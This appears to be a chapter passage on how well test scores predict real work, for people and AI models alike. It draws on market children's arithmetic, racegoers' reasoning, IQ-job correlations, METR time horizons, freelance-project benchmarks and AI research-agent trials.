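Giving a model reference material increases the knowledge available to it without changing the model. In 2025, Lyu and colleagues let models of moderate size draw on a large, carefully chosen collection of web text while answering questions. Scores were higher than those of the same models without the collection, by 10% on a broad test of school and professional subjects, 14% on graduate-level science and 19% on competition mathematics. Even tests of reasoning therefore depend partly on available facts and worked examples. Some of the retrieved passages may have closely resembled the questions,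 in which case part of the gain came from looking up solutions.

### When knowledge is the bottleneck

Lenat and Feigenbaum's account of how added knowledge affects performance helps explain why these results differ. They argue that an agent needs some minimum knowledge even to state a problem. Above this minimum, each additional piece helps more than the last until the agent is competent, which takes between 50 and 1,000 rules in many narrow tasks. After that, more knowledge mainly helps with rare cases.

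The medical student who scored 30 in the MYCIN test was probably not yet competent, so a month with a good textbook might have helped him more than learning to reason better. But if two specialists who know the same textbook meet an infection it doesn't describe, the better reasoner has the advantage. The claim that working with knowledge matters more than having it is therefore most convincing for agents that already know the basics and have to deal with change, and least convincing for beginners in a settled subject.

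Knowledge and reasoning also strengthen each other. Gignac and Szodorai cite research in which people who already knew more learned new tasks better, and a study that followed chess players, in which the more intelligent players gained more from practice. Over a lifetime, someone who reasons well will usually accumulate more knowledge, which makes later problems easier. A test on a single day can't show how much each contributed to the result.

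An agent can use knowledge stored outside itself. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute human achievement to enormous communities of knowledge that language, especially written language, made possible. A library can't solve problems by itself, but it holds far more knowledge than any of its readers, few of whom could rediscover much of it. When people can easily look facts up, memorising them matters less, and finding, judging and combining them matters more. People still need some knowledge to begin with, since a gardener who has never heard of fungal diseases won't think to look one up when her roses develop spots.

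## Observations of people and machines at work

A gardener with sick roses has to decide what to look up, whom to ask and when they are healthy enough. Test designers usually make these decisions in advance, so skill may not carry over between tests and work, in either direction. Studies of people and machines have found that it carries over only partly. Indian children who calculate prices almost flawlessly at a market stall often can't divide on paper. General ability tests predict job performance only modestly. In one large set of freelance projects, the best AI system on record matched the professionals' work in about one project in six.

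### Market stalls and school sums

Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, studied five children who worked as street vendors in Recife, Brazil. Posing as customers, the researchers asked what various purchases would cost. Later they gave each child similar calculations as a formal test. The children got 98% of the questions right on the street, 74% when the test put the sum in a short story, and 37% when it showed only the numbers.

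One 12-year-old charged 35 cruzeiros for a coconut. When a customer wanted four, the child worked out that three cost 105, added the price of one more and said 140. The same child multiplied 35 by 4 on paper and got 200. The child had added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, instead of afterwards.

Five children are too few to show how common this pattern is. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover buyers asked for unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a 200-rupee note. The seller had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them, and give 163 rupees in change.

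In Delhi, the researchers also tested 200 schoolchildren of similar age, almost none of whom had ever handled a sale. These children sold goods at a pretend stall. The table shows the percentage who answered correctly, including on a second try where the researchers allowed one.

| Problem | Market children (%) | Schoolchildren (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales at a real or pretend stall | 96, 99, 97 | 63, 51, 69 |
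| Imagined sale of one item at its usual price | 96 | 96 |
| Imagined sale of two items in unfamiliar units | 61 | 94 |
| Written division | 15 | 56 |

Which group looks better at arithmetic depends on the row of the table. The schoolchildren had pen, paper and unlimited time, while the market children did their real sales in their heads. The schoolchildren were also a full grade ahead on average, so the table can't show how selling by itself affects a child's arithmetic.

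Banerjee and colleagues checked several other explanations for the market children's success. The unusual quantities made it hard to rely on memorised prices, only 2% of the Delhi children got help at the stall, and paying children for correct answers made no difference. The children could apply their skill to new prices and goods, but less well. As the imagined sales became less like their own trade and needed more steps, they increasingly used pen and paper and the methods they had learned at school.

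People also use some of what they learn in school when they work on the street. *Candy Selling and Math Learning* reports that candy sellers who had been to school used limited parts of school mathematics in their trade.

The written test and the market children's sales each measure a real skill, and an examiner needs both to see how general that skill is. An examiner who used only the test would badly underestimate the children's capacity, while one who watched only their sales would expect them to manage a division that 85% of them got wrong.

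### Racegoers and their IQs

Ceci and Liker made a stronger claim about adults in *A Day at the Races*, first published in 1986. They recruited 30 men who had gone to horse races for years, and classed 14 as experts because they were good at predicting starting odds from the facts in the programme. Each of the 30 then compared an unnamed horse with a standard one 50 times, which let the researchers work out how he combined the facts.

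Ceci and Liker found that men who were experts at judging horse races combined facts about a race in a complicated way. For example, how much weight they gave a horse's speed depended on several other facts about the race. The experts' average IQ was about 100, much like that of the non-experts, and some experts with IQs in the low 80s reasoned in a more complex way than non-experts with IQs above 120. Ceci and Liker concluded that IQ had little to do with this kind of reasoning.

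Detterman, who had run the 1986 symposium on intelligence with Sternberg, published a critique with Kathleen Spry in 1988, arguing that the data didn't support so strong a conclusion. The small sample alone is a serious problem. With 14 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 before statisticians would usually rule out chance. If the true correlation between IQ and complex reasoning were 0.3, a study of 14 experts would fail to detect it more than 80% of the time.

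The choice of people also matters, because men who were bad at betting may have given up years earlier, and those who stayed may have made up for a low IQ with unusual interest or practice. Predicting the odds also means predicting how other people will bet, which isn't quite the same as picking winners.

The study still shows that some people with low IQ scores can reason in complex ways about a subject they know well. An IQ test would have been a poor guide to who could do this at the track, though skill there wouldn't have predicted much about how well someone reasoned on other subjects. In a follow-up, *A day at the stock market*, Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn found that such knowledge didn't transfer to an unfamiliar situation until someone pointed out the similarity. The men seem to have had the knowledge they needed without seeing that it applied.

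### Predicting how well people do their jobs

In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on hiring and estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance. In 2022, Paul Sackett and three colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.31.

The two estimates differ mainly because of a statistical correction. Suppose a firm hires only applicants with high test scores. Its staff then differ little in their scores, so diligence and other qualities account for more of the differences in their work, and the correlation among staff is lower than it would have been among all the applicants. Researchers can correct for this if they know how much more the applicants' scores varied. If the correlation among staff is 0.31 and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as much, the corrected figure is:

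0.31 × 1.5 ÷ √(1 + 0.31² × (1.5² − 1)) = 0.44

Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much for the way hiring narrows the range of test scores. The earlier researchers had estimated this narrowing from studies in which firms tested applicants, then applied the same correction to studies in which firms tested existing employees. Firms had usually hired those employees without the test, so the range of their scores had narrowed much less. Critics replied that some correction is still needed because firms also select people by interview or qualifications. The true figure could therefore be somewhat above 0.31. A 2024 analysis by Sackett and another group of colleagues, limited to studies from this century, found only 0.22.

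If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, the higher scorer is the better worker in 67% of random pairs when the correlation is 0.51, 60% when it is 0.31 and 57% when it is 0.22, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An employer who hires thousands of people can profit from this small advantage, but a score is a weak guide to how well any one of them will work.

Part of the weakness may lie in how employers measure work. Most studies use a supervisor's rating, which reduces a whole job to one number and may partly reflect how much the supervisor likes the person. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, point out that one car mechanic may specialise in diesel engines and another in transmissions, so expertise even in a single trade may have several dimensions. They also write that much of the current controversy in their field centres on the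 role of cognitive ability in acquiring expertise.

### Time horizons for machines

The best-known attempt to express AI models' test scores in terms of work comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on more than 200 tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, measured in human working time, though the model may finish much sooner.

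Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. On METR's type of curve, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by the same number. If both figures are taken as exact, Mythos Preview's odds fall from four to one at 3 hours to even at 16 hours, so that number is about 1.8.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
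|---|---|
| 64 hours | 24% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 3 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 91% |
| 4 minutes | 99% |

The relevant row depends on how serious a mistake would be. A programmer who can check the result in a minute may accept 50%, but someone running a payroll needs a figure near the bottom of the table.

The gap between 16 hours and 3 is also wider than compounding errors alone would produce. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of every task, a model that succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of tasks lasting about 5 hours. Tasks of the same length therefore probably differ in how hard they are for the model.

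METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so it gave Mythos Preview only a lower bound. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which cut the figures for some recent models by up to 20%. It warned that its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. METR also acknowledges that most of its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that real work is messier. The people who set the task times were often new to the material, and someone who already knew the project might have needed less time.

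### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, most of which clients had already paid for. The projects came mainly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each included the client's brief, the files needed and the professional's finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

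The researchers first tried marking the AI systems' work with a checklist for each project. This often failed because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. So they asked three people to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least as good as the professional's, and took the majority view. The judges agreed 94% of the time.

The best system, Manus, succeeded in 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Some failures were crude, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Nearly 18% of all submissions had corrupt or unusable files. Systems did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and charts for the web.

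Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these later results:

| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |

Part of the rise may come from a better setup. The newer models had a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved it or the budget ran out. An employer would care about the final result, but comparing that result with 2.5% doesn't separate progress in the models from progress in the software around them.

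The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge. It had tuned the judge to match people's overall verdict on earlier AI models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times as much as people did. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it to notice the mismatch, and AI agents are still bad at that sort of task.

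On these projects, success doesn't fall as the human working time rises, so a time horizon can't summarise it. Current models still can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's 16-hour figure is based on tasks mostly from one field, where length is a better guide to difficulty, so it doesn't show that models can do 16 hours of architecture work.

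### Two research projects

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, chose work with a much vaguer goal than those in freelance briefs. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and hired processors, and had to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the result.

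They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One author complained that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and made "a huge leap" to the conclusion that no such signal could.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to patch one fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

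The failures were mostly of judgment. On the personas question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive experiments, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of looking for a better approach.

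The agents adapted well to machine crashes, where they could tell what had gone wrong and when they had fixed it. They adapted badly when a hypothesis failed, because they had no way to tell whether to give it up, test it properly or start again. A test with a fixed goal would probably not reveal this weakness.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the questions, knew that an AI had written the work. Many human submissions to the same conference also fail. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's harness, and saw nearly all the same faults. Both papers also broke the conference's nine-page limit, which a non-expert can check. Newer models may do better, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

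### Selection, tools and help

Work exposes an agent to a variety of situations that an examiner might not think of, and often requires the agent to decide what counts as success. But someone observing an agent at work has much less control over the conditions than an examiner does, and success can have causes other than the agent's own capacity.

Selection can bias these observations. Firms hire people they expect to do well, and people tend to give AI systems jobs they expect them to manage, so a record of successes may cover only easy cases. Researchers also select which tasks to study. The freelance projects leave out work that involves talking to the client or belonging to a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, note that the remaining work is well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do the whole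 job. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI on more than 6,000 job tasks and found broad, gradual progress, but only on text-based tasks that a language model could attempt.

Credit is hard to assign when someone has help from tools or other people. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gets more done with GPT-6 Astra, although he finds it does nothing he couldn't do himself. Someone who saw only the finished work would have trouble telling whether Goertzel or the model had made the important choices. Children at a market stall may also have help, so Banerjee and colleagues recorded who helped them.

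Familiarity with a task makes intelligence as hard to judge at work as in tests. An employer has no reason to mind if a plumber has fixed a hundred identical boilers, but an examiner learns little from those repairs about how the plumber would handle a new kind of boiler.

At Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that the institute's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In a later test of six models, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard for an employee, although two of them lead Epoch AI's own capabilities index.

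The index and the staff's low marks could both be accurate, because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, while the office tasks require a model to gather its own context and use several tools. Burnell and colleagues treat tests of separate abilities and trials of whole jobs as complementary, because the tests can help explain why a system fails and the trials can help a firm decide whether to use it. Likewise, a trader in Delhi who needs someone to run a stall tomorrow should look at a child's sales, while a teacher deciding what that child should learn next should look at the child's written division.
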